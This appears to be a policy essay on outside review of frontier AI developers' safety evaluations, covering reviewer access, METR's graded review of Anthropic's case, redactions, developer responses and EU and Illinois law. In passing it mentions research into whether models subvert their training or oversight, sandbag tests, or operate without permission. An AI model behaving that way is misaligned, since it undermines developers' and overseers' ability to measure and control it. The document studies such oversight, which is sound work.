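How much access a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. A reviewer can spot a badly designed survey question in the written plan, but needs the transcripts, and probably a way to rerun the test, to find out whether a weak harness caused the test to miss a hacking skill. Reviewers should therefore state the question that each request for access would help answer. If the developer refuses a request, it should give its reasons, as the *Embedded Assessments* paper recommends, and the reviewer can then report which question remains open.

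Companies have already given outside reviewers less access than their promises suggested. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo, one of the four, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months with access limited by agreed rules, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert their training or oversight, so the design of OpenAI's biology and hacking tests will still need other reviewers. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what the six people couldn't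 examine.

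## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

Once a reviewer has reached a conclusion, they have to write it up so that the developer knows what to fix and outsiders know how far to trust the result. The developer may also have a say in what the public gets to read.

### Judging each claim separately

A developer's argument for safety usually contains several claims, and a single overall verdict hides which of them are weak. METR therefore picked out five claims when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about automated research, and judged each in up to three ways. Adequacy of information is about whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily fill. Analytical rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement is about whether METR believes the claim, using evidence from any source. METR's updated review gave these verdicts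 on four of the claims:

| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Information | Rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't yet fully automate research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
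| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Not applicable | Sufficient | Agrees |

The second row is the most useful to Anthropic because it shows a doubt that an overall verdict of "agrees" would have hidden. METR believed that the model couldn't replace researchers and that the risk was very low, but it wasn't sure that the first claim established the second.

METR also grades each issue by how much it affects the developer's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect it. METR's original review listed no critical issues, five significant ones, including the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a no, and four minor ones, including the small number of people surveyed.

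METR says it would probably have called some of the issues critical if it hadn't had its own evidence that the risk was low. Someone who read only the grades might therefore think that Anthropic's argument had no serious faults, although METR considered the evidence for it inadequate. A reviewer could avoid this by first grading the developer's evidence on its own, then separately giving their overall judgment based on everything they know.

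A finding is easier to act on if it includes what would resolve it. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves 25 of 50 hacking tasks, and the model solves 18. The reviewer discovers that the harness lost the model's notes in 12 of the 32 failures. The finding should ask the developer to fix the harness, repeat those 12 tasks, and withdraw its conclusion that the model isn't dangerous if the model solves at least seven of them, which would bring its total to 25. If the finding said only "elicitation was inadequate", it would be true, but the developer could respond in almost any way. The reviewer should treat the issue as critical until the developer has repeated the tasks, because the new results could overturn the conclusion.

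### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Reviewers need to be able to say, as METR did here, that a developer reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. If they can only approve or reject a developer's case, they have to either endorse evidence they consider weak or dispute a conclusion they believe.

A verdict that the conclusion was right but the evidence was inadequate can sound milder than it is. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of months of uneventful public use, evidence that existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer working before the release would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's argument. So if a reviewer reaches this verdict after a release, the developer should treat its method as having failed, even though the release did no harm.

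The reviewer should also state what they agree with and what they dispute in the same sentence, which makes it harder for the company or its critics to quote only the part that suits them.

### Who controls the published text

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document with more of the evidence. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Sending the list first gave Anthropic a chance to clear up misunderstandings before METR wrote a review based on them. METR delivered two finished reviews on 27 April and published them on 8 May, nine weeks after starting.

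The original review covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the updated review allows for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. Publishing both is good practice because it preserves the record of what went wrong. Someone who read only the updated review's summary would learn that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original. Because Anthropic hadn't yet made the corrections, METR promised a further update if the corrected report differed from what it expected in any way that mattered.

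METR's nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic let the company redact sensitive information from both reviews. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It used neither power. It had also let METR talk publicly about the review from the start, so people would at least have noticed if nothing was published. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to make redactions but not veto publication.

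The terms have varied a lot since then, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and later publications show. The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission.

| METR publication in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research, May | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
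| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving its use | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's text | That Anthropic had been able to edit it |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

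The terms didn't improve steadily. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the final text. Four months later, Anthropic could edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote for the Mythos 5.1 system card, though METR had to sign off on the final wording.

If companies can veto a review or withdraw from it silently, the published reviews can mislead readers even if every sentence in them is true. Suppose outsiders carry out ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers would see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75%, when 60% of all the reviews were favourable. Announcing each review when it starts would let readers count the ones that never appeared.

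A reviewer may also hold back without being told to. METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the *Frontier Risk Report*. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is good practice, but the high bar for challenging redactions is more worrying because readers can't judge the redactions that METR chose not to challenge.

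A reviewer should ask for an agreement that gives the company no veto or right to edit, and that limits redactions to reasons listed in advance. The agreement should also set a date after which the reviewer can publish even if the company hasn't replied.

### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's November assessment tested how well these arrangements work when the evidence is commercially valuable. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

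METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of its forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

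The evidence that readers can still check leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. METR's view that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, also relied on evidence that outsiders can't see.

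Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster research could have worsened the danger METR was studying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in October Anthropic had said it was having outside evaluators "share evidence and reasoned conclusions", and three weeks later the public received the conclusions with much of the evidence redacted.

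Redactions can also hide a developer's doubts. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The early warning threshold depended on a doubling, so the public version left out the doubt most relevant to whether the threshold had been reached. A reviewer who can read both versions should say whether the public one sounds more confident.

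Cotra made the case for open evidence in September, before these redactions. She argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, which is hard for competitors to share privately. It also lets scientists outside the industry take part, and they have less to gain from moving fast. And it helps everyone see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts limits on this openness, and notes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

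Anthropic's reason and Cotra's first argument conflict only where the same information would help competitors with both safety and speed. An estimate of algorithmic progress may well do that, but most of what a methodology reviewer criticises wouldn't. For example, a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a survey had no answer below 50%, or that a developer chose its cut-off after seeing the score. For biological tests, the main danger is that published questions could help an attacker, but a reviewer can usually describe a design fault without printing the questions.

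The redactions led to a political dispute. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. Anthropic had a week to supply it or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

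Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but said this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is stronger because Anthropic's stated worry is about other AI developers, and a parliamentary committee isn't one, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

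A second reader, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could settle some of this without publication by reading the redacted evidence and reporting whether it supports the conclusions. METR could also have stated what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone, so that readers could see how much the redacted evidence changed its conclusions.

### What makes developers respond

Developers often give no public sign of acting on outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Casper, Singh and colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers counted 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own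 safety frameworks.

Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

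The 86% would include problems that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the outsider, so it isn't the share of findings they ignored. The study also concerns faults in models more than faults in tests, so a developer that repaired a bad evaluation after a review probably wouldn't appear in these figures. The low rate of documented responses is still a problem, because outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix.

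The reviews described earlier suggest that changes requiring little work are the most likely to be made. Of the nine issues in METR's original review of the February case, METR expected Anthropic's corrections to remove two, and both needed only a change of wording. One correction was to make clear that a participant had never answered the key question, and the other was to add the word "modest" to a description of the improvements the survey had asked about. The other seven issues, which called for a better survey or a stronger argument, remained in the updated review. OpenAI did more work on gpt-oss, including building a new test, but it had asked for the advice before its main run and had limited the reviewers to changes it could make in time.

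A reviewer can make findings harder to ignore by agreeing with the developer at the start that it will answer every significant or critical one in writing. In each answer, the developer should name the person responsible and say whether it accepts the finding, rejects it or will deal with it later. If the reviewer publishes the answers beside the findings and notes which fixes they have checked, readers can see what happened to each finding. The reviewer should also send the review directly to whoever decides on the release, since a testing team may not be able to delay a release.

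The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, responses, repairs and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test whether such rules would work for AI.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, European law comes closest to regulating how developers design these tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Under the more detailed but voluntary Code of Practice, tests should be valid and reproducible, and elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. These requirements cover design, but terms such as "state of the art" leave a lot open to dispute.

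Companies that sign the Code also have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes. There are exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Under the Code, these evaluators test the model themselves, so a company can comply without letting any of them review the design of the company's own tests.

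Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to examine the design of an evaluation, but no rule requires a developer to get its test plan approved before a release.

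Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary. The auditor will mainly check whether the developer kept the commitments in its own safety framework. Specific commitments, such as using a set computing budget or a helpful-only model, can be checked, but a developer that committed only to "rigorous testing" could pass the audit with an evaluation that would miss the capability.

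### Advice or the power to delay

METR's reviews of Anthropic and the outside review of gpt-oss were advisory, which has some advantages. A developer can be more open with a reviewer who can't delay its product. Anthropic gave METR an internal critique of its own report, which it might have been slower to share if the critique could have delayed a release. Advisory reviewers can also raise a doubt without first proving that it justifies a delay.

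The disadvantage is that the developer can release the model before anyone has resolved the doubts. METR published its review of the February case months after Opus 4.6 entered public use, so even a critical finding would have come too late to affect the release.

Letting reviewers delay a release would avoid this problem but create others. Developers would argue over every grade and might show reviewers less. A mistaken reviewer could hold back a useful model, so reviews would need a deadline and a way to appeal. Somebody would also need the authority to enforce the delay, as the FDA has for drugs.

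A short, automatic pause is a reasonable compromise. A critical finding could hold up a release for at most 15 working days, while the developer reran the test, narrowed its claim or explained in writing why it disagreed. The developer could then release the model, and the reviewer would publish the finding and the developer's reply. If a company released six models a year and reviewers wrongly raised a critical issue in one review out of five, false alarms could delay its releases by a total of about 18 working days a year. A second reviewer could confirm each critical grade to reduce false alarms.

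For an open-weight model, which the developer can't take back, the release should probably wait until the developer has resolved the finding.
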